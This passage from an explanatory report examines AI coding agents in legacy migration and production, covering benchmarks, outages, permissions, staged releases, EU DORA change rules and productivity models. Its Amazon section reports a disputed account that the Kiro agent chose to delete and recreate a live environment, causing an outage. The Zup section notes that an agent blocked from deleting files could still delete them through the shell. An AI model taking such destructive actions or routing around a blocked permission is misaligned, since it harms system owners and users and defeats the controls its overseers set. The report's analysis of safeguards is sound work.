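| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |

Teams made no decision on most requests, which reflects their priorities more than the code. Of the requests they did decide on, they merged 81% of the C++ changes and 33% of the Python ones. One developer called a Python change very useful, but said part of it broke some unit tests and wished the system had run them first.

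Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the stronger checks, but they also name other differences that could explain it. The C++ projects were more alike, so a fix for one often worked for many others. The C++ campaign also started earlier, had a part-time engineer to support reviews and may have seemed less risky. The merge rates also understate how useful the Python changes were. In 34 of the 51 repositories where teams rejected the AI's migration, they later completed it themselves, and in 14 of those they reused most of the AI's changes.

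The Python campaign also needed facts that weren't in the source code. Production logs showed which version of Python a program really ran on, which scripts anyone still used and which libraries were installed on each group of servers. Corchero and colleagues consider this information essential for packaging migrations, but they didn't measure its effect in a controlled test.

The campaigns fit the idea that AI migrations succeed when the edits are repetitive and a reliable check already exists. They can't establish which condition matters more, because Google's identifier migration and Bloomberg's C++ campaign had both. The Visual Basic rewrite had varied features, and nobody compared the old and new versions until the agent had finished.

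Upgrading a program to a newer version of Java, as Amazon's tool Q Code Transformation does, should be one of the easier cases for preserving behaviour, because the language stays the same and many existing tests will still run. Ziftci and colleagues cite a study of developers using the tool, which found that success still depended on keeping people involved.

Rewriting COBOL in Java is a harder kind of migration, because the code changes completely and any old tests may need the mainframe to run. Anthropic claimed that teams could modernise COBOL "in quarters instead of years", but its guide to checking a migration drew on the company's own recent software, which is a much easier case than a program from 1987.

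AI tools also do worse on larger codebases. Corchero and colleagues cite RepoMod-Bench, a benchmark for modernising whole repositories, in which the pass rate fell from 91.3% for repositories under 10,000 lines to 15.3% for those over 50,000. Each of the two modules in the Visual Basic study has more than 200,000 lines.

### Keeping old behaviour through a whole release

Companies also have to preserve old behaviour when they add to a system without rewriting it. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 48 tasks from seven open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code for one release and the release notes for the next, and has to make all the changes the notes describe. The reference solutions edit 21 files on average.

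Each task has 874 tests on average, most of which already pass before the agent starts. An agent solves a task only if every test passes at the end. The researchers also calculate a score for partial progress, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks even one test that passed at the start.

The paper's text gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but its full results table lists higher scores for GLM-4.7 (39.6%) and GLM-5 (37.5%). Both scores depend heavily on the agent program. GLM-4.7 solved 19 tasks with one program and only two with another. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% is wide, running from about 15% to 39%.

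The tasks that no model solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, compared with fewer than two for the easiest group. Agents in the Visual Basic study also did much worse on larger pieces of work. The headline score doesn't distinguish between agents that broke old behaviour and agents that failed to finish the new features.

These scores are also getting old. GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of smaller bug fixes, but only 22.9% of those in SWE-EVO. By September, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on the smaller fixes, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Current models would probably do better on SWE-EVO's whole releases too, but the published results don't show by how much.

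### Tests that pass but no longer check anything

Any intended change to a system can make some of its tests out of date, so a company that has recorded its old system's behaviour in tests has to keep them current. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents can do this, using 314 tasks built from changes to ten open-source Java projects. The agent gets the new code and the old tests, and has to find and update the affected tests and add any that are missing.

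One change affected how jsoup, a library for processing web pages, indents its output. Some tests failed immediately. Another test kept passing because it removed all the line breaks before comparing the results, but it no longer checked whether the layout was right. The developers rewrote that test and added one for the new layout.

The researchers compared the agents' choices with what the projects' developers had done. The table gives averages for seven combinations of model and agent program. The F1 score combines the two percentages before it and is low if either is low.

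| What the change did to the tests | Developers' test changes the agents found (%) | Agents' test changes that matched the developers' (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made an existing test fail | 68 | 53 | 60 |
| Left a test passing but out of date | 42 | 31 | 36 |
| Created a need for a new test | 45 | 64 | 53 |

Overall F1 scores ranged only from 45.7% to 49.4%, even though the models came from six developers. GPT-5.3 Codex scored highest, followed by GLM-5 at 49.3%, and newer models may have improved on this. An agent could also lose marks for a sensible choice that the original developers didn't make.

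The agents typically ran the tests, repaired whatever failed and ran them again, so they had no reason to look at tests that passed. A simple tool that followed direct links in the code found 66% of the affected tests, more than any agent did, but 98% of the tests it flagged didn't need changing. The agents were much better at producing tests that run, scoring between 88% and 99%.

At the insurer, somebody might have written a test years ago that compares only the first eight characters of each record in the nightly extract. After the move to ten-digit policy numbers, which adds two zeros on the right, that test would still pass for every old policy without checking the last two digits.

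## What happens when AI-assisted changes reach production

In a test environment, a developer who finds bad output from the insurer's batch job can delete it and run the job again. In production, other systems have used that output by morning, and fixing the code doesn't undo what they did with it.

Live data also keeps changing before anyone finds the fault. If a new version of an insurer's system puts wrong premiums on 40,000 policies on Monday night and nobody notices until Wednesday, restoring Monday's backup would fix the premiums but erase two days of new policies and address changes. The insurer would have to work out which values the fault changed and repair only those, probably with another new program.

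Some actions can't be undone. The insurer can refund a payment it took by mistake, but the customer may have gone overdrawn by then. It can't recall a letter or a report that the regulator has already read.

Shared database accounts can also give an AI agent more access than it needs. The credentials a program or person uses to log in to a database, such as a password or a digital key, determine what they may do there. Suppose the insurer's batch job, reports and support staff have all shared one account since 1998. That account has to allow everything any of them needs, including deleting records. An agent that uses it to look up a single policy could also delete the whole policy table, and the log would show only the shared account's name.

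Faults spread along dependencies too, and small changes can combine. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, who heads technology at Spotify, describes an incident on 24 June 2026 in which new podcast episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours. A scheduled batch job was competing with the episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had made each episode need more of it, and a scheduling bug had cut the system's throughput by about 10%. Singer calls these causes ordinary and doesn't blame AI. But a reviewer, human or AI, who saw only one of the changes would have had little reason to expect the delay.

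### The deleted environment at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, who said engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service runs. Deleting and recreating can be a sensible way to repair a test environment, where an interruption does little harm.

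Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed misconfigured access controls. The table combines it with the company's statements to GeekWire and other news outlets.

| Question | The newspaper's report | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped working? | A customer-facing system, for 13 hours | Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions; the interruption was "brief" |
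| What was the cause? | Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment | User error: the engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Who had to approve the change? | No second person; the tool had the same permissions as its operator | By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts |
| Was there a second incident? | Yes, involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS; the event took place elsewhere in Amazon |

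Both sides agree that the interruption affected AWS's cost-management features and that an AI tool was involved, though Amazon called its involvement a coincidence. They also agree that AWS made peer review mandatory for production access afterwards. They disagree about the interruption's cause and severity. In its post, Amazon doesn't say how long the interruption lasted or whether Kiro deleted anything.

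The two explanations of the cause are compatible. Excessive permissions can explain why a deletion was possible, but not why an agent would choose one. Amazon argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The permissions did allow that, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete a live environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the published statements include no figures.

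Kiro's default request for authorisation also differs from peer review because it goes to the person using the tool, who may be working from the same mistaken assumptions. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

### Four outages in one week

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March 2026, according to the Financial Times. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one left shoppers unable to check out or see prices for six hours. Amazon blamed that outage on an erroneous code deployment, according to Tom's Hardware. None of the published accounts establishes that AI wrote the code or caused the deployment.

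The dispute is mostly about an internal briefing note. According to Futurism, the Financial Times reported that the note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. Roytburg adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting to discuss it.

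Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader effect than it should have.

Amazon's reply doesn't directly contradict the reported note. The note described a trend dating back to the third quarter of the previous year, while Amazon's reply covered about a week of outages. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, as when an engineer types a command that an AI tool recommended. Outsiders would need a list of the earlier incidents and their causes to settle the matter.

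The wiki incident isn't in dispute, but Amazon's description of its cause is open to question. An engineer could have read the outdated page and made the same mistake without AI. But someone reading the page directly might have noticed its date or known that the team had changed its procedure, and advice from a tool can hide both clues. The incident combined outdated information with a failure that had wide effects, and companies with old systems are often exposed to both.

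The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon also denies introducing any such requirement. CNBC, which obtained internal documents, reported that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site.

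### A survey of AI-linked outages

News reports can't show how common such incidents are, since most companies don't publish theirs. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports on a survey by Undo, a company that sells debugging tools. In July and August, Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Of these leaders, 81% said their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

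The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it. They reported that engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. In addition, 93% said a false statement from an AI tool had led someone to misdiagnose a fault. These figures are managers' recollections and estimates, and the sponsor benefits if companies worry about debugging.

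The 81% also doesn't show that AI-assisted changes are riskier than others. Consider a company that uses AI for a fifth of its changes and has ten incidents in six months, each caused by one change. If AI-assisted changes fail exactly as often as the rest, the chance that at least one incident involves AI is:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

So even if AI had no effect on reliability, about 89% of such companies would have an incident to report. A more useful survey would compare the failure rate of AI-assisted changes with that of other changes, on systems of similar age and difficulty.

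### Permissions and approvals

The most direct safeguard is to give an agent access only to what it needs. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Brazilian technology company did this with its agent, CodeGen, which edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer. The agent's most useful tool is the shell, which runs any command a developer could type, including ones that delete files or overwrite a project's shared history.

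Zup lets a team switch off the agent's shell, block particular commands in a configuration file, or require a person to confirm every command. The system also records everything the agent does, so the team can work out what went wrong.

After the team stopped CodeGen from deleting files directly, CodeGen could still delete them with a shell command. The insurer could have the same problem if it removed an agent's permission to delete policies but let the agent run the batch job, which can overwrite the whole master file. The insurer would have to consider everything the agent can do with all its tools combined.

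CodeGen's model is instructed to read a file before editing it, but the software doesn't enforce this. That may be acceptable for edits that a developer can reverse. In production, an instruction never to delete customer records is much weaker protection than an account that lacks permission to delete them.

If a developer must approve 40 file edits and commands in a session, and each approval takes 30 seconds, the approvals take 20 minutes. Zup reduced this burden by letting the agent read files without asking. Even so, developers typically began in the mode that requires approval and switched to autonomous mode as they gained confidence. Pinto and colleagues consider this gradual change important for adoption.

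It's less suitable as a safeguard for production, because a developer's confidence comes mostly from ordinary tasks. If an agent made 200 good edits to the insurer's portal, its developer would reasonably stop checking each one. But that record would be little help in deciding whether the agent should run a command on the master file. The insurer could let developers choose the mode for their own copies of the code and still require a second person to approve anything that changes production.

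Waiting for a second person's approval takes longer than clicking a confirmation button, especially if the only colleague who understands the batch job is on holiday. The check also depends on what the reviewer knows, so a colleague who would probably stop an agent from deleting the policy table might well approve a block of policy numbers beginning with 7.

For large or risky tasks, Zup also offers a planning mode, in which the agent lists its intended steps and waits for the developer to change, approve or reject them. A developer who saw that a plan included deleting an environment could reject it before the agent acted, and reviewing the plan would take less time than confirming every command. The Zup report draws on the team's experience and doesn't measure how many incidents any of these controls prevented.

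### Staged release and rollback

Companies can also limit the damage from changes that everyone has wrongly approved by using a staged release, which gives the new version to a small share of users or records first. Spotify releases a new version of its app to 1% of users and, if nothing alarming appears, to everyone the next day, according to ByteByteGo's *How Spotify Ships to 675 Million Users Every Week Without Breaking Things*.

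If the insurer has a million policies, it could process a random 10,000 of them with the new batch job. A fault that affects every policy would then do a hundredth of the damage. For a fault that affects a share *p* of policies, the chance that the sample contains at least one affected policy is about 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,000.

| How common the fault is | Policies affected after full release | Chance that the 1% sample contains a case |
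|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10% |

The sample has to be random for this to work. If the insurer took the easy option and started with a single block of policy numbers, it would test only one class of insurance, because the first digit marks the class.

Someone or something also has to notice the fault. LeadDev recommends releasing medium- and high-risk changes gradually and automatically returning to the old version if errors or response times cross a threshold. That works well when a fault makes a program crash or slow down, but a batch job that calculates the wrong premium runs at normal speed and reports no errors. The insurer would also need a business measure, such as the average change in premium since last month, and someone who knows what a normal change looks like.

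Returning to the old version, called rollback, may take minutes for a service that only displays information. For the batch job, the team has to restore the old program, repair the stored data and send corrected files to everyone who received the wrong ones. Rehearsing the rollback on a copy of the system would show whether the team can restore the backup before the offices open and whether the old program can still read the new records.

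Staged releases and rehearsals both take time. If the insurer collects premiums monthly, it may have to wait a month to see a full payment cycle on the first 1% of policies.

### Spotify after its changes doubled

Spotify had to reconsider its controls because AI increased the number of code changes. Monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Singer argues that AI-assisted code isn't inherently worse, but that Spotify's ways of measuring and maintaining quality have to keep up with the faster pace. Even if the quality of the average change stays the same, more changes lead to more failures. If one change in 1,000 fails, a company that goes from 10,000 changes a month to 20,000 gets 20 failures instead of 10.

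Spotify relied heavily on automation before it used agents. Its system for updating many programs at once has merged more than 2.5 million maintenance changes, most of them without human review, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. The company later extended the system to more complex changes made by agents, and recently used it to complete a Java migration across its backend services in three days.

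This year, an automated upgrade to a software dependency passed Spotify's checks but failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't say that an agent made the change. In response to the failure, Spotify is strengthening its safeguards, adding rollback capacity and scheduling automated changes during the working hours of the teams that own the affected software.

The scheduling rule means that people who understand the software are available if something breaks. But if a team works 40 hours a week, the company won't release updates during the other 128 hours, even though an agent can prepare them then.

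Spotify also found that a fallback can stop working without anyone changing it. When one of its regions fails, the company sends that region's traffic to another. Earlier this year, the receiving regions had less spare computing capacity, which Singer attributes to demand for AI across the industry, and users noticed problems that had previously been trivial. A rehearsal from two years ago would not have revealed the shortage. After an incident in May, Spotify doubled its reserved capacity at the edge of its network.

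In the mobile app, individual releases looked fine while small problems accumulated. If 20 releases in a row each make an app 1% slower to open, the last one takes 22% longer to open than the original (1.01^20 ≈ 1.22). Checks that compare each release only with the one before it can't catch this, so someone also needs to compare the current version with a much older one.

Spotify's experience is probably better than a company like the insurer could expect. Spotify can release its app every week and send traffic to another region. A company whose core system runs one large job a night has fewer places to stop a bad change.

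### What EU law requires

EU law requires financial firms to use some of these safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) is better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, and is unrelated to Google's DORA research team. It covers banks, insurers, investment firms and other regulated financial companies, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*.

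The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains the detailed rules on software changes. Its change management articles apply to all software changes, with no exception for those an agent writes. The second column below is an interpretation of how the rules apply to the insurer, assuming it operates in the EU.

| What the rules require | What this would mean for an agent |
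|---|---|
| The functions that approve a change are independent of those that request and implement it (Article 17) | The developer who gave the agent its task can't also approve the result |
| Firms identify ways to abort a change or recover from a failed one, and who is responsible (Article 17) | Someone has to prepare a way back before the agent's change goes live |
| Users are identifiable for their actions at all times, and firms limit shared accounts as far as possible (Article 21) | The agent needs its own account, or records that separate its actions from the developer's |
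| Access follows the principle of least privilege (Article 21) | An agent that only explains code gets no right to change production |
| Test environments store only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data, with limited exceptions (Article 16) | The agent can't normally test its work on an exact copy of customers' records |

According to the Financial Times, an AI tool at AWS had its operator's permissions and could make changes without a second person's approval. The same arrangement at an insurer would be hard to reconcile with several of these rules.

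The rule on test data protects customers but can make errors harder to find. If the insurer replaces every policy number with a random one, the first digit no longer matches the class of insurance. A test of the regulatory report would then produce meaningless totals even if the agent's code were right. The insurer could keep the first digit and randomise the other seven, but only if whoever prepares the data knows what the first digit means.

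The Commission's rules also let a firm use a faster procedure for urgent changes, as long as adequate safeguards are in place and the firm documents, reassesses and approves the changes afterwards. An agent could therefore help repair a failed batch job at 3 a.m., but the firm would still have to approve the fix later. Smaller firms that qualify for a simplified regime must still ensure that all changes are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented, and verified", according to the European Union's *Article 38 ICT project and change management* (2024).

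Article 17 doesn't explicitly require the approver to be a person, so a firm might argue that a second AI agent could approve routine changes if it belonged to a function independent of the developers. That argument would be weak if the developers could change the second agent's instructions, or if both agents used the same model and tended to miss the same faults. The Malta Financial Services Authority's *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* tells firms to assess the risks of new technologies such as AI, approve changes before they go live and test their rollback procedures.

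These articles don't require monthly release weekends or a managers' meeting for every change. A firm could run its tests and record the results automatically, and have an independent reviewer approve a small change the same day. If a change waits four weeks for a release slot, the cause is usually the firm's own policy.

### Separation of duties in financial reporting

Companies also separate these roles to protect their accounts. In the United States, section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of listed companies to assess each year whether their internal controls over financial reporting are effective. The section doesn't mention programmers, but because software calculates many of the figures in a company's accounts, companies commonly prevent the people who write that software from putting it into production themselves.

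At the insurer, a developer who could do both might change the batch job to waive the premium on a friend's policy. Premium income would be slightly too low, and nobody else would have seen the change. An honest mistake could get through in the same way and affect far more policies.

Adding agents can make this separation look stronger than it is. If a developer tells one agent to write a change, a second to review it and a third to release it, the log may show three different accounts, but one person controls them all. To keep the duties separate, the insurer could put another team in charge of the reviewing agent's instructions and the credentials for releasing code, so that the developer's agent could write changes but not release them.

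## How review, testing and release limit the gains

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time between a request and its release. If an agent doubles the speed of coding, the whole job takes 85% of the original time, so delivery is about 18% faster (1 / 0.85 ≈ 1.18). Even if coding took no time, the other steps would still take 70% of the original time, and delivery would be only about 43% faster (1 / 0.70 ≈ 1.43).

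In general, if coding takes a share *p* of delivery time and becomes *s* times as fast, delivery speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (1 − p + p / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the earlier example of the insurer's copybook change, coding took three of 30 working days. That makes *p* 0.1, so no coding tool could speed up delivery by more than about 11%.

The formula assumes that the other steps take as long as before. They could get shorter if agents also help with testing, or longer if extra changes have to wait for review. The formula also describes only one change at a time. A team with several changes under way might release more of them each month even if each one still takes 30 days.

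At many companies, finished code takes a long time to reach production. In the survey by Google's DORA research team for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), about 44% of respondents said a change took more than a week to get from commit to production, while 24% said it took less than a day. Faster coding should help the second group more.

### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from faster coding reaches released software. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity records and Microsoft's internal data on which AI tools they used.

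The researchers used a matched event study to compare developers before and after their first use of an AI tool with similar developers who had never adopted it. They matched each adopter with a non-adopter who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They then measured how far each person's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption had moved from its previous average.

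The table gives the percentage increases. A commit is a saved set of related code changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software. The last row is the sum of the three separate estimates.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228.2 | 35.9 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Interactive agents | 741.3 | 109.1 | 65.5 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
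| Agents that work alone | 658.3 | 33.6 | 71.8 | 13.8 | Not estimated |
| Total | 1,627.8 | 178.6 | 148.3 | 52.9 | 30.5 |

The cumulative effects are about 180% on commits, 50% on projects and 30% on releases. The releases figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves and the researchers couldn't isolate their contribution.

People may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%, much smaller than the 109% for interactive agents.

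The gains also varied widely by developer and tool. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company's full-time developers are probably more like the most active group. The gain in releases came mostly from Claude Code users, whose releases rose by 29%. The estimates for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero, though with wide margins of error.

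Counting releases can also understate how much new software reaches users. If a project publishes one version a month and AI doubles the number of features in each, the number of releases doesn't change. The same would be true of the insurer's monthly release weekend. So the fall from 180% to 30% doesn't prove that five-sixths of the extra work was wasted.

Releasing software also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat through 2025.

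The study covers only public repositories, not enterprise or internal software. The insurer requires more approvals than most open-source projects, so its loss between commits and releases would probably be larger. The adoption data also end in December 2025. Among early users of Claude Code, commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November, as expected if the gap is temporary. That analysis looked only at commits, so it doesn't show whether releases rose too.

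### A model of the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with further work, such as review, coordination and design decisions. When AI increases the output of one stage but people do the same amount of work at the next, only part of the increase carries over to the next stage.

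How much of the gain gets through depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is above one, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate it at 0.25, which means extra code is a poor substitute for reviewing and integrating it.

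Suppose the previous stage's output becomes *A* times as large and human effort at the next stage becomes *H* times as large. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of:

(w × A^ρ + (1 − w) × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *w* is the weight on the previous stage's output, and ρ is (σ − 1) / σ, where σ is the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3.

Take equal weights of 0.5, AI output 2.8 times as high (the 180% increase in commits) and unchanged human effort:

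(0.5 × 2.8^−3 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

Total output rises by only 24%. As AI output grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero and the result approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, so the total gain can't exceed 26%.

The equal weights are only illustrative, and the ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. With the same weights, output could at most double at an elasticity of 0.5 and reach eight times its original level at 0.75.

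In the researchers' best fit, the previous stage's output has a weight of 0.75. They chose the weight and the elasticity to match the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. The predictions below come from applying the formula to each stage in turn, using the rounded weight and elasticity.

| Stage | Measured increase with autocomplete (%) | Model's prediction (%) | Prediction with unlimited code (%) |
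|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51 | 54 | 59 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 32 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Projects | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

According to the model, a tool that helped only with writing code could raise releases by at most about 9.5%, and autocomplete comes close to that. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from files, commits and pull requests, which all rose much more than would be expected if agents helped only with writing code.

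The model is deliberately simple. It uses the same weight and elasticity for every stage, and the researchers fitted both to five numbers. They call the model suggestive and don't claim to have identified how software production works. It also holds human effort fixed, although a developer who spends less time coding could spend more time reviewing colleagues' changes. Its ceiling on gains is therefore lower than it would be for a company that moved people to the slowest step.

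### Speed and instability in DORA's survey

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025. Those who used AI more heavily reported that changes reached production faster and more often (higher throughput), but also that more releases failed or needed unplanned repairs (higher delivery instability).

In DORA's 2024 research, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. A year later, AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, but still with higher instability.

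DORA found no evidence that unstable delivery did less harm where people used AI more. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout. These results do not support the argument, made by some people, that failures matter less if a team can repair them quickly with AI.

These results compare survey respondents, and DORA warns against reading them as proof of cause and effect. The measure of AI adoption combines how much people relied on AI, how often they used it and how much they trusted its output. Someone on a well-run team may trust AI more because good tests catch its mistakes. The survey is also old by the standards of coding agents, since 61% of respondents said they had never used AI in agent mode.

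In the foreword to the same report, Gene Kim, who helped start the research that became DORA, describes an AI pilot at the sportswear company Adidas. His account doesn't come from the report's survey. Teams with loosely coupled systems and fast feedback reported productivity gains of 20% to 30%, measured by commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. Teams tightly coupled to the company's enterprise resource planning systems, which typically run functions such as finance and stock control, had slower feedback and saw little or no benefit.

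Kim took the example from a book he wrote with Steve Yegge. The foreword doesn't give the number of teams in each group or explain how the company compared them. The teams differed in both coupling and speed of feedback, so either difference could explain the result. The pilot shows what might plausibly happen at the insurer, but one company's experience can't establish a general rule.

The survey identified seven conditions that made AI's benefits larger, and loose coupling isn't one of them. Three of the seven are working in small batches, giving AI tools access to internal data, and having a good internal platform (the shared tools that developers use to build, test and release software). Where the platform was poor, AI adoption made almost no difference to the organisation's performance.

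DORA also sorted teams into seven groups. The "legacy bottleneck" group, whose teams spend their time reacting to unstable systems, contained 11% of respondents. Another 17% were in the "constrained by process" group, whose teams have stable systems but inefficient processes. The second group is the strongest support for the organisational view, but DORA doesn't report how much AI helped each group, so the survey can't show which problem limits the gains more.

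### What the return depends on

A company could still profit from AI even if much of the extra code never reached users. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) includes a calculator for estimating the return, with a worked example of a company that has 500 technical staff, each costing $176,000 a year.

| Item in the first year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Licences, training and infrastructure | −$5.07 million |
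| Lost productivity while people adapt | −$3.30 million |
| Developer time saved | +$11 million |
| Revenue from extra features | Almost +$1 million |
| Cost of additional downtime | −$0.34 million |

After subtracting the cost of downtime, the benefits come to about $11.6 million, against an investment of $8.4 million. That is a 39% return, and the company recovers its investment in about eight months.

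These are sample inputs, not measurements from real companies, and DORA calls the result a "high-uncertainty estimate". The estimate of lost productivity assumes output falls by 15% for three months. DORA expects most companies to follow a J-curve, in which performance dips while people learn the tools, check more code and adapt their testing and approvals, then rises above its old level. The report says nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last.

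Almost all the benefit in the example comes from saved time, which DORA values as developers the company doesn't have to hire. The $11 million is 12.5% of the company's payroll for technical staff. With everything else unchanged, the company would need to save about 8.8% of its developers' time to break even in the first year. At 10%, the return would be about 13%, and at 5% the company would lose about 40% of its investment. DORA cites Stanford research that found that gains on complex legacy code were often 10% or less.

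Saved time is worth that much only if people can use it productively. At a company where changes wait for a monthly release, developers might spend the saved time preparing more changes that wait in the same queue, but the calculator would still count those hours in full. The extra revenue from features, which depends more directly on what the company releases, is less than a tenth of the total.

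The downtime figure shows how a small rise in instability adds up. The example company goes from 50 releases a year to 56, and its failure rate rises from 5% to 6%. Expected failures rise from 2.5 a year to 3.4, about a third more, although releases increase by only 12%. Each failure lasts four hours and costs $100,000 an hour. A failed nightly run could easily cost the insurer more than that, so even a small rise in the failure rate might cancel out the benefit of releasing more often.

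### What has eased and what remains

More recently, CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests software, analysed more than 22 million workflows from August 2026. Its newsletter, Confident Commit, reported the analysis in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026). A workflow is an automated series of steps, such as building a program and running its tests. Workflows on the main branch check the shared version of the code, while those on feature branches check changes that developers or agents are still preparing.

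| What has improved | What hasn't |
|---|---|
| Main-branch workflows succeed more often, after falling to a five-year low | The median main-branch workflow still runs about 1.7 times a day, almost the same as in the second quarter |
| Workflows finish faster, even though teams run more checks in each | Feature-branch activity has grown 40% since the first quarter, but main-branch activity only 17% |
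| Developers repair a broken main branch sooner | The busiest 5% of main-branch workflows run 10.4 times as often as the median, up from 9.1 times a quarter earlier |

Early in the year, AI-generated changes were often too large and broke the build. Teams now seem to handle such changes better, but most are still slow to merge finished changes into the shared code, and the best teams are moving further ahead of the rest.

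CircleCI suggests that companies may be using their extra capacity to start more work instead of finishing it. A less worrying explanation for the growth in feature-branch activity is that agents may test many drafts of the same change before anyone sees it. The data don't cover what happens after a change is merged into the main branch, so a company could merge daily and still release monthly. CircleCI's customers have already automated their builds and tests, which the insurer may not have done for its mainframe.

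Having more changes in progress makes each one take longer if the team doesn't also finish more each week. The newsletter explains this with Little's law, which John Little published in 1961. In a stable system, the average time a change takes equals the number of changes in progress divided by the number finished per week. A team that finishes ten changes a week and has 20 in progress takes an average of two weeks per change. If agents let it work on 40 at once but it still finishes ten a week, the average rises to four weeks.

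The law applies only if changes leave about as fast as they arrive. Suppose the insurer's AI agents produce 20 changes a week and its reviewers can handle ten. The backlog grows by ten every week. After eight weeks, 80 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait another eight weeks for review. By then the code around it may have changed so much that someone has to redo part of the work.

*AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools. Teams that use AI also said in this survey that the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability difficult to judge. The survey doesn't compare review times before and after the teams adopted AI, so it shows that teams report a problem but not how large it is.

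### AI in review and testing

If people can't review code as fast as agents write it, an obvious response is to use agents for reviewing too. The formula above shows how much this could matter. With equal weights, making commits 2.8 times as numerous raised the next stage's output by 24%. If AI also doubled what each reviewer could handle, the result would be:

(0.5 × 2.8^−3 + 0.5 × 2^−3)^(−1/3) ≈ 2.27

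Output would rise by 127% if commits and review capacity both increased. Doubling review capacity without any extra commits would raise it by only 21%. The two improvements raise output far more together than separately, so a company that has already sped up its coding has the most to gain from faster reviews.

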